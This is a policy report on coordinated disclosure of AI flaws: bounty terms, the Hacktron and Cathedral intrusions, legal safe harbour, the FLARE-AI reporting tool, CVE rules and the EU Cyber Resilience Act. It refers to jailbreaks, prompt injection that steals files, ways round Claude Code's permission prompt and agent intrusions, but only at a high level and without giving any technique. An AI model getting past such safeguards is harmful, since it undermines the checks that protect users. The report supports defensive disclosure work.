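Finders can't tell on their own whether such text is real or invented, because both look the same from outside, but the vendor can compare it with its logs. *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes how Uzonyi was using ChatGPT normally and received what looked like a stranger's medical records. A reviewer closed the report on Bugcrowd as not reproducible without a check of the logs, and Uzonyi's next report was flagged as a duplicate. After a third, OpenAI reopened the case and said that an internal review had found a real technical fault, which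 "occurred only in narrow conditions". It fixed the fault and paid $2,000, and the report received the highest priority rating.

Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the records were genuine, but writes in the account of the correspondence that OpenAI did not confirm this. The top rating suggests something worse than an empty query, though it doesn't prove that the records belonged to a real patient. Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to the vendor's logs examine any report of leaked personal data before a triager closes it, which would have helped in both cases. Uzonyi's experience also suggests that the 2025 finder might not have got a better first answer through Bugcrowd.

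### What a finder agrees to

Bounty terms usually ask a finder to test only the listed systems, take no more data than the proof requires and keep quiet until the vendor agrees to publication. In return, the finder may get money, credit and a promise of no legal action. The finder mainly gives up control over when the flaw is made public. If the vendor rejects the report or leaves the flaw open, the finder may go unpaid and still not have permission to warn anyone.

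When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in 2023, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, called its nondisclosure rule "shortsighted" (Culafi, TechTarget). She argued that good researchers refuse to sign such agreements when payment isn't guaranteed, and that the public should hear about flaws OpenAI decides not to fix.

By July 2024, OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules required finders to keep details confidential until the company authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. That is milder than the permanent ban the 2025 finder described, but OpenAI could still withhold permission for longer. Its general policy is less strict. In a copy from June 2026, OpenAI asks finders not to publicise a flaw while it is working on a fix, and aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. An automatic receipt like the one sent in May 2025 would arguably meet that aim.

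OpenAI's practice has varied. During the argument over the 2025 report, a member of its security staff said that the company was happy for researchers to publish once it had dealt with a flaw. A year later, Uzonyi asked to publish after the repair, and OpenAI refused because its analysis was still under way. In the meantime, Uzonyi could say only that they had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". Bugcrowd now lists the report as disclosed, so OpenAI presumably agreed later.

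In its bounty terms, dated 7 May 2026 on HackerOne, Anthropic says it fully supports a finder's right to publish, but it forbids finders to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it gives written permission. The terms set no time limit for that decision. On the same day, Anthropic closed its separate disclosure programme to new reports and directed everyone to the bounty, according to HackerOne's record of the old programme. The old programme placed the same condition on publication, so finders did not lose a less restrictive way to report.

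Anthropic is stricter when it finds the flaw itself. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time it gives other vendors from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the shorter deadlines apply from 2027, and that Anthropic chose them because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. The same reasoning applies to flaws in Anthropic's own products, but a finder who gave Anthropic 30 days and then published without its confirmation would break its rules.

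In its bounty terms, Anthropic says it is working on a broad repair for flaws that let commands get past Claude Code's permission prompt, the kind of flaw Rehberger found in several rival products. It welcomes reports of these flaws but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the repair will cover them. A finder could receive no payment and have to stay silent until the repair is finished. Users get no warning in the meantime, though a single thorough repair may well be better than a series of small ones.

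Vendors have good reasons to want some control over publication. Publishing before a fix is ready can help attackers, and a finder can be sincere but wrong, as the 2025 report shows. A flaw may also affect another company that needs time to prepare. These reasons justify a delay, but most of them no longer apply once the vendor has checked the finder's report and released a fix, and silence after that mainly protects the vendor's reputation.

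Finders may also worry about setting a deadline. Anthropic's terms forbid threats to disclose a flaw "in an irresponsible manner" and give legal protection only to "unconditional" reports. An ordinary 45-day deadline is probably safe, because Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks finders to include any publication plans in their reports. But Anthropic alone decides whether a finder has acted in good faith.

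Both companies handle reports about what their models say separately from reports of security vulnerabilities. Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreaks and similar problems. OpenAI has a form for them and doesn't pay for these reports, but in March 2026 it opened a second bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Finders with a borderline report have a better chance of having it considered if they choose the right programme.

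### Hacktron's access to OpenAI accounts

On 25 July 2026, the security company Hacktron got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through them into OpenAI's internal code. Hacktron started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. A flaw in the software that handles uploaded images gave Hacktron control of the forum. A separate fault in OpenAI's sign-in system then exposed the accounts of people who had logged in to the forum.

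*Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), Hacktron's own account, gives the dates and times. The team had control of the forum by about 06:00 UTC and sent a report through Bugcrowd between 08:00 and 10:00. That afternoon it entered the employees' accounts to show how serious the problem was. It proved its access, without needing to read anything sensitive, by opening a harmless proposed change in OpenAI's main code repository. The team added this to the report, contacted friends at OpenAI directly and stopped testing at about 15:30. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after the first submission.

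Hacktron also reported the forum flaw to Discourse, which replied on a Sunday, had a fix ready on Monday and published an advisory on Tuesday. OpenAI closed its case on 1 September with a $6,500 payment. Hacktron published 12 days later, leaving out a link at OpenAI's request.

When it paid the bounty, OpenAI said that its rules explicitly excluded testing of the forum hosted by Discourse, and that the money was for the fault on OpenAI's side. OpenAI had therefore not permitted the first step of Hacktron's attack, and the finding it paid for, at least as Hacktron demonstrated it, depended on that step.

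A strict reading of scope would have discouraged Hacktron from reporting the flaw, leaving anyone who logged in to the forum at risk until someone else, possibly an attacker, noticed it. But OpenAI could hardly have given permission to break into Discourse's systems. Hacktron can also be criticized for entering employees' accounts several hours after reporting the flaw, when it could have asked OpenAI to confirm the consequences. However, a triager might have underrated a report about a forum, and the proposed code change made the danger hard to dismiss.

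### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral is a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. In October 2026 it reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the test ran under Anthropic's disclosure programme. The agents got in through business software from outside suppliers, which neither company has named. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

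Anthropic and Cathedral agree on how Cathedral got in but disagree on how significant the breach was. Anthropic says that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The systems did contain some business contacts and basic user account records. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the suppliers' products. If so, the 12-hour figure leaves out much of the effort.

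Anthropic says its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The wording implies that other activity went unnoticed. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and it switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of Washington Post reporting, says Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty rules, not giving an honest account of everything it had done in Anthropic's systems, and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

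Anthropic did not say publicly which rule it meant, but its published terms suggest several possibilities. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that suppliers own or run, even those with an Anthropic web address. The bounty terms do not repeat that exclusion, so a finder who read only those could have missed it. They tell finders to avoid the content of communications, except what they come across by accident, and to report any data they see. They also forbid telling third parties about a flaw without written confirmation. The Post saw a draft of Cathedral's report, and a government official told the newspaper that it had circulated within the administration. None of the coverage mentions whether Anthropic had agreed to either disclosure.

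Cathedral's defence is hard to reconcile with the rule on communications. Its draft described what some of the Slack messages were about, so a person or an agent had apparently read at least part of them. How much they read is important, but only the two companies have the records. Cathedral benefits from a dramatic result because it sells security tools to government agencies and companies, while Anthropic benefits from a modest one.

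Alex Stamos, now head of security at Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post and considered the problem serious. He said that connections to outside software are difficult for every company but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His criticism of Anthropic can be true even if Cathedral broke the rules.

OpenAI paid Hacktron, which had gone outside the company's scope and into employees' accounts, while Anthropic publicly accused Cathedral of breaking its rules. Some of the difference may be explained by Hacktron's restraint with data and its 50-day wait before publication, whereas Cathedral's findings were in the press within a month of its report. But Anthropic's terms also forbid attacks that compromise other people's accounts, so Hacktron's attack would have broken them had Anthropic been the target. A finder who breaks into accounts this way depends heavily on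 the vendor's goodwill.

### Legal protection

The main US law on breaking into computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It criminalises accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is allowed, and lets companies sue over some losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second offence, ruling that a person who is entitled to see certain files does not break this law merely by using them for a forbidden purpose. The ruling helps a finder who examines data in their own account much more than one who gets into somebody else's.

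In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The department defined this as testing done solely to find or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make people safer. Companies can still sue, states can still prosecute under their own laws, and the department can change the policy. Hacktron's harmless code change fits the definition fairly well. Cathedral's case would probably depend on how much its agents read and why.

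About one in five of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied offer a safe harbour, which settles some of the questions the policy leaves open. This promise not to sue binds only the vendor that makes it, so OpenAI could not waive Discourse's right to sue, nor Anthropic that of its suppliers.

Anthropic promises not to pursue finders who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. The policy includes the rule on publication, so someone who publishes without confirmation may lose protection for testing they have already done. Confidentiality terms can therefore restrain even a finder who doesn't care about the money. OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules were broader in one respect, as they extended safe harbour to research on model behaviour.

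Vendors can adopt HackerOne's standard wording, which treats good-faith security research as authorised. In 2026 HackerOne added a safe harbour for AI research. Ordinary wording may not clearly cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous or biased answers, because a chatbot can give such answers without having a security flaw.

Anthropic does not appear to have adopted the new version. In HackerOne's record of the bounty terms, the fields for both the new version and the older standard are empty, although the disclosure programme that Anthropic closed in May was marked as covered by the older standard. The empty fields don't prove that Anthropic withdrew anything, and the bounty still has the company's own promise. But finders who reported through the old programme had a standard text to rely on, and those who use the bounty may need to check which terms now apply.

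New state laws on AI do little to fill these gaps. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines bills in seven states. By August, those in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut had become law. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for finders, found no safe harbour in any of the bills for authorised research that uses a powerful AI model, and no new offence or duty for researchers. The bills require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents.

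Disclose.io is concerned about an indirect effect of the bills. A developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to make its models refuse security questions, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask whether the user has permission to test. Hacktron, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to examine the forum's image software, and a stricter filter could have blocked that request.

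The bills, however, concern disasters, typically those causing more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No normal security test comes close to causing that much harm. Disclose.io accepts this but argues that developers will restrict any ability that could in theory contribute to such harm. It presents this as an inference and notes that AI companies were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills.

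Connecticut's law comes closest to recognising people who find security flaws. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond the access granted, that damages data or a system, so a test done with the owner's permission is not a cyberattack. The law does not require an AI company to help with the test, and it would not have settled the dispute over either intrusion of 2026, because both disputes were about what the owner had permitted.

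## The proposal for a common AI flaw report and a coordination centre

The usual procedure for reporting flaws works best when the flaw is a security hole and one vendor can fix it. Many AI flaws don't fit that description. A bias in a chatbot's answers, for example, may appear in several companies' models because those models were trained on similar data.

Since 2024, a loose group of researchers has been designing a reporting system for such flaws. They started with a definition, then worked on a standard report and a centre that would pass it to every affected company. They released a demonstration in July 2026.

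### What counts as a flaw

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's "defined intent and scope". The intent is what the developer built the model to do and how well it should do it. The scope sets out the model's limits, including known problems the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. Both belong in the model card, a public document describing the model.

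This definition allows for the mistakes that every model makes. Suppose the maker of a malware detector states that the detector misses one malicious file in ten. A single missed file is an expected error, but a fair sample in which the detector misses three in ten would show a flaw. The vendor checks the sample first. If it rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder.

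The obvious weakness is that the developer writes the card that determines what counts as a flaw. If the card contains few commitments, few flaws can be reported against it, and Cattell and colleagues admit that the card for one of Mistral's models was too sparse for their process. They propose a "common use" clause, which makes flaws in a particular use reportable once enough people use the model that way, even if the developer never listed that use. They don't specify how many people that would take.

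The group tested the idea in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports and paid finders who showed that the model's documentation needed to change. Better documentation helps people decide whether to use a model, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. A developer that volunteers for such a test is also likely to be more receptive than most.

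Later work by some of the same authors uses a broader definition. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a written or implied security policy, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021). *FLARE-AI* extends this to any policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A finder can then report a problem even if the developer has no written policy on it, but disagreements are harder to settle without one.

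### The 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, proposes a standard AI Flaw Report, legal protection for researchers, bounties that cover more than security, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre and Appel, two of its authors, summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The proposal calls for developers to promise not to sue researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the rules. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. The proposal also calls for protection from account bans, since a researcher who loses access to a model can't finish testing it (Stanford HAI, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, 2025).

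The wider bounties would pay for reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws, as OpenAI's second bounty has since partly done. Staff from HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which both sell bounty services, helped write the paper. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets offer HackerOne's own programmes as a model for AI.

An invented case shows what the standard report would contain. A small company sells Welsh councils a website assistant built on model A, which it rents from a larger company. Residents who ask in Welsh about bin collections often get a correct answer, but in English. A finder asks models B and C, from two other companies, the same questions and gets the same result.

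The fields below come from the 2025 proposal and from FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and others have since built. FLARE-AI requires the first six.

| Field | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Reporter | The finder's name and email address |
| System | The council assistant, version 3.1; models A, B and C, with their version numbers |
| Time | 4 May 2026, 09:10 to 11:40 |
| Kind of flaw | Hazard: no harm so far and no obvious use to an attacker |
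| Description | Questions in Welsh often get answers in English |
| Impact | Worse service for Welsh speakers |
| Steps to reproduce | Ask the ten attached questions, each in a new conversation |
| Frequency | Model A: 34 of 100 attempts; B: 29 of 100; C: 41 of 100 |
| Policy violated | Model A's card lists Welsh as a supported language |
| People affected | Welsh-speaking residents |
| Session identifiers | Attached, so that each company can find the conversations in its logs |
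| Publication | Not yet published; planned for 4 June |

A triager who knows how often the flaw appears can decide how many times to try reproducing it before closing the report. Session identifiers could have helped OpenAI's reviewer check Uzonyi's report of leaked medical records against the company's logs.

Several other fields are included because the companies that receive reports asked for them. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know the exact version and how the finder reached the model, because they sell one model through many products. Most of the 12 existing reporting systems the team surveyed collect only the model's name. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about publication.

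The first questions on FLARE-AI's form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the form directs the finder to the authorities and accepts nothing further, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

### How a shared flaw would travel

Without a coordination centre, the finder in the Welsh case has to contact at least four companies. When the FLARE-AI team surveyed the forms for CERT/CC and for Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's security programmes, they had a combined 30 or 31 required fields, compared with six on the team's own form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

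With a centre, the report would travel like this:

1. The finder submits it once, with tags that name the assistant and the three models.
2. The centre's staff check it and pass it to the organisations concerned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests subscriptions, so that Meta would receive everything tagged with the name of its Llama model and a government agency everything tagged as affecting cybersecurity.
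3. The centre also looks for companies the finder doesn't know about, such as others that have built products on model A.
4. If the flaw is sensitive, the centre sets a publication date for everyone and decides on requests for more time.
5. After that date, the public can read the report.

When the finder sends separate emails, nobody is responsible for the third and fourth steps. The finder can't know who rents model A, and a company that publishes early may expose its rivals' customers. The finder may also get no answer. Barton-Cooper describes sending a serious jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025 and receiving only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

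A finder would do best to report to the coordination centre first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second company about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks explicitly allows this, but it pays nothing.

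A centre still couldn't make a company fix a flaw, just as HackerOne couldn't get Cursor to answer its reminders. But it would keep a dated copy of each report, which could put some companies off joining. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a record of known risks can help people sue a developer for negligence, and they suspect this gives companies a reason not to acknowledge reports. Not acknowledging a report would be less useful if the centre also had a copy.

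### Workload and money

Small companies would probably get more reports. If twenty people notice the same flaw and each selects the same five recipients, FLARE-AI could send 100 messages. A centre whose staff read and merged the reports before forwarding them would send five.

Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software to detect them. The paper's summary of major design changes doesn't include such software. The FLARE-AI team concedes that small developers may struggle to adopt the system, since large ones have more resources to process machine-readable reports. The team mainly responds that adoption is voluntary and that complete, standard reports are quicker to triage, though it hasn't yet measured whether they are.

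Many people who would handle these reports are already overloaded. More than 700 people registered for a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July on flaws discovered by AI tools. Participants said that their workloads had risen sharply and were hard to sustain, and that automation had given limited relief. They were discussing ordinary software flaws, but in a small company the same engineer would have to read those reports as well as reports of AI flaws.

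In return, the centre would warn the council-assistant company about flaws in model A. At present, the company may learn of them only when a customer complains. It can't retrain the model, but a warning would let it add a check on the language of each answer.

Longpre and Appel do not say who would run the centre or pay for it. In April 2025, the group was talking to partners about a pilot, according to Stanford HAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to grade jailbreaks and AI companies to pay the bounties. The companies would therefore be funding a body that judges their own failures. The two also propose publishing each model's number of jailbreaks and time to repair, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

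CERT/CC is the closest existing organisation to such a centre. But it sometimes turns down good reports for lack of staff, and complaints about biased or misleading answers could add far more work than it has now. It may be best for CERT/CC to handle security flaws and another organisation to handle the rest, though a finder would then again have to know which kind of flaw they had found.

### Secrecy and disputes

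The FLARE-AI team acknowledges that a collection of unrepaired flaws that work on several models would be valuable to attackers, so it avoids keeping one. Finders can create and download a report without storing it on a server, and can choose who receives it. Developers would get the full technical details, while public databases would get only what is safe to publish.

Storing nothing protects FLARE-AI better than it protects the reports, because each recipient keeps a copy. A report sent to ten companies could leak through the least careful of them. The paper also describes a service that would let recipients search for reports and export them in bulk, which is hard to reconcile with storing nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add identity checks for people who submit jailbreaks, but these checks would not prevent leaks from recipients.

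Secrecy hardly matters for flaws like the Welsh one, because attackers gain nothing from the report and residents may be better off knowing about the problem at once. If a centre applied a standard embargo to every report, it would delay useful warnings about these flaws for no benefit.

Disagreements over what counts as a flaw may be harder to resolve. In the Welsh case, the maker of model A lists Welsh as a supported language, so the English answers are a flaw under the 2024 definition. The council-assistant company may never have promised Welsh, in which case the same answer is a flaw in the model but not in the assistant. If enough residents use Welsh, the answer could also count as a flaw in the assistant under the common-use clause.

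The panel could be busy even if few finders appealed, because OpenClaw's maintainers rejected more than half of the reports they received, and few AI vendors accept reports about toxic or misleading content at all. Cattell and colleagues expect finders and developers to settle most cases themselves, which seems optimistic. They suggest giving the panel's job to expert panels that others have proposed for auditing AI systems, which would avoid the need to set up a new body.

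FLARE-AI accepts every report and leaves recipients to decide what counts as a flaw. Its designers concede that any list of reportable flaws reflects particular views about acceptable behaviour. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and the decision would appear in published statistics. This seems more realistic than a binding panel because companies might agree to it.

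### What exists so far

The main result of the proposal is FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and released it on 1 July 2026. The paper describes sending a report to dozens of recipients, but Zhu and colleagues call the released version a demo that delivers reports to only "a few organizations". For other recipients, finders can download the finished report and send it themselves.

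One working connection is to VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report and, if it merits action, contact the affected developers and companies that use their models. This is close to what the coordination centre proposed in 2025 would do, at least for security flaws. Neither the university nor Zhu and colleagues describe a flaw that a company has fixed as a result.

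AI companies have also begun sharing information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind exchange information about jailbreaks, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members share. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including NVIDIA and Cisco, announced the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that members must disclose incidents and near misses in which AI agents break into other people's systems or leak confidential information. In both schemes companies report to one another, so outside finders get no new place to send their reports.

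### CERT/CC and the CVE Program

CERT/CC was handling AI flaws long before FLARE-AI. In 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber showed they could fool the model in Cylance's antivirus software. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it never received a CVE number, while a flaw that allowed the model in a Proofpoint product to be copied did. Cattell and colleagues use the two cases to argue that the existing system had little precedent for judging such flaws.

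CERT/CC now says that many of the disclosure problems it first listed for internet-connected devices also affect AI systems. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads Carnegie Mellon's AI security response team, told the university that people who find a flaw in one model are not checking whether other vendors' models share it. She thinks many AI flaws probably go unreported.

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVE records for machine-learning flaws, but such records are much more common now. Most of the AI flaws with CVE numbers in the cases above let an attacker steal data or run commands, which fits the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability.

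Other AI flaws are unlikely to qualify. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, advise against treating behaviour without a security impact as a vulnerability, which rules out the Welsh flaw. They also advise against counting ways around "inherently imperfect" defences as vulnerabilities, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault. Most jailbreaks probably fall under this rule, although someone could argue that a jailbreak that works on almost any request shows that the defence is ineffective.

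Two other rules could help finders. Numbering authorities should normally accept a vendor's decision that its product has a vulnerability, so a company can number its prompt injections if it wants to. An authority must also let people request a number without accepting terms that would prevent publication of the record. An authority that doesn't do this loses its right to handle the request first, and the finder can go to another one.

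According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security company Zafran, a working group has been drafting advice since August 2024 on which AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The CVE programme's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies number flaws they find with AI in other people's products. If the vendor isn't a numbering authority, the AI company can publish a record after 72 hours unless another authority has done so. For flaws outside the CVE system, Cattell and colleagues proposed a parallel set of records called "Common Flaws and Exposures".

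### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes between security and behaviour in its publication rules. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (27 August 2026) follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy and follow it.

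Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific repair is feasible. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same weakness, as the proposed centre would do on a larger scale.

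Most other problems, such as flattering users, manipulating them or producing hate speech, count as behavioural flaws. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any notice before publishing. It considers whether the developer could and would fix the problem in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or merely stop people from choosing a safer product. Under these rules, it could publish the Welsh flaw immediately.

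The third condition for a security vulnerability makes sense because an embargo achieves little if nobody can fix the flaw. But it may conflict with Transluce's decision to count universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, as security vulnerabilities. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of them from a few examples. If Google is right, many universal jailbreaks would fail the condition. Transluce could still withhold the details under a separate exception for information that would do more harm than good.

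Transluce may also publish a flaw without first notifying the developer if the developer lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers. Most AI vendors promise no safe harbour, so many could first learn of a flaw in their product when Transluce publishes it.

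## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and security standards for AI products

Vendors, bounty platforms and finders set most of the rules in these cases themselves. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes companies' approach to disclosure until now as mainly voluntary. This is changing in the EU, where *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (European Union, 2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, obliges companies that sell software or connected devices to accept reports of flaws and repair them, even if the companies are based elsewhere.

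Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required vendors to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. A separate duty to be able to receive and act on reports from finders starts only on 11 December 2027, and the Act sets no deadline for answering a finder.

### Duties towards finders

The Act applies to anyone who develops software, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even if they give it away as part of a business. From December 2027, these vendors must provide an address for reports and "put in place and enforce" a policy on coordinated disclosure. Users must be able to find a single point of contact easily, and the vendor can't make them deal only with automated tools. Cursor might not have met that last requirement in December 2025, when its security address depended on an automated invitation that never went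 out.

According to the Act's recitals, which explain the rules but are not binding by themselves, the policy should set out a structured process that gives the vendor time to fix a flaw before the details become public. Finders should also be able to report through a national response team, anonymously if they wish. Vendors can choose to pay bounties.

A vendor must fix flaws "without delay", in proportion to the risk, and provide free security updates. It must normally do so for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Once an update is out, the vendor must publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected product and what users should do. It may postpone publication in justified cases, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. Silent fixes like the one Cursor made after Manifold's report would be hard to defend under this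 rule.

The Act sets no deadline for sending a finder an acknowledgement, an assessment or a progress update. A regulator could still argue that a vendor which leaves a serious report unread for months has broken the requirement to fix flaws without delay. The requirement to "enforce" a disclosure policy may also help, since a vendor that promises a reply within five business days could have to explain why it ignored its own policy. But this gives cautious vendors a reason not to state a response time, and most AI vendors already state none.

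The Act does not protect security researchers from legal action either. It encourages EU countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but leaves the decision to each country.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't require faulty code, so it includes many AI flaws. A prompt injection that steals files seems to fit, but the Welsh chatbot flaw does not.

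### Reporting attacks to the authorities

The other duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on somebody's system without permission. A finder's demonstration does not count, and according to the recitals, flaws discovered in good-faith testing should not require notification. Vendors must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, for example when an attacker inserts malicious code into its updates.

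| Stage | Flaw under attack | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a repair or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The vendor sends these reports through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirmed on 14 September that the platform was running.

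The start-up in the invented case sells an installed assistant, so the Act would cover it. Suppose the same report arrived in March 2027, and at 09:00 on 10 March the engineer found that a stranger had used the leak to take a customer's files. The early warning would be due by 09:00 on 11 March and the fuller notification by 09:00 on 13 March. If the start-up released a fix on 14 April, the final report would be due by 28 April. It would also have to tell the affected customers about the flaw, even if the agreed publication date had not arrived. If nobody had exploited the flaw, the start-up would not have to report it to the authorities.

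The reporting duty would therefore have made no difference to most of the finders in these cases. Tenable, HiddenLayer and Mindgard reported flaws that attackers could use, but none of them described a real attack.

A flaw can stay under embargo after it is reported to the authorities. The CSIRT that first receives the report normally passes it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is available, but can hold it back while the finder and vendor are coordinating a disclosure. The European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays on 11 December 2025.

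It may be hard to prove when the 24 hours began. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), the Commission considers a vendor aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guide adds that the platform does not yet record when a vendor became aware of an exploited flaw, so vendors need their own records. A vendor that never opens its security mailbox could claim it never made an assessment.

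From December 2027, the Act will let anyone report a flaw to a CSIRT or ENISA, which gives finders a partial remedy when a vendor ignores them. If a finder reports a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the CSIRT must inform the vendor without undue delay, and the vendor will then find it hard to claim it didn't know. The Act does not require this for other flaws, and CSIRTs may handle compulsory reports first.

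### Fines, relief for small firms and later changes

A vendor that breaks either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover exceeds €600 million. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act and must consider the company's size when they set a fine.

They may not be able to impose these fines for late reports yet. The reporting article took effect early, but the article on fines has no exception from the general start date of December 2027. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still calls 11 September 2026 a "Key Enforcement Date".

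Small firms get only limited relief. A company with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. It still has to send the early warning, and it can be fined for missing the 72-hour deadline or for having no disclosure policy. It can also use simplified paperwork and get help from its national CSIRT. The headcount includes staff at linked companies, so Cursor is very unlikely to qualify now that SpaceX owns it.

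The original text of this exemption mistakenly covered every kind of fine except those for breaking the reporting rules, the only fines relevant to it. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed this in July 2025 by correcting the paragraph numbers. Anyone reading the 2024 version could conclude that small firms have no protection from these fines.

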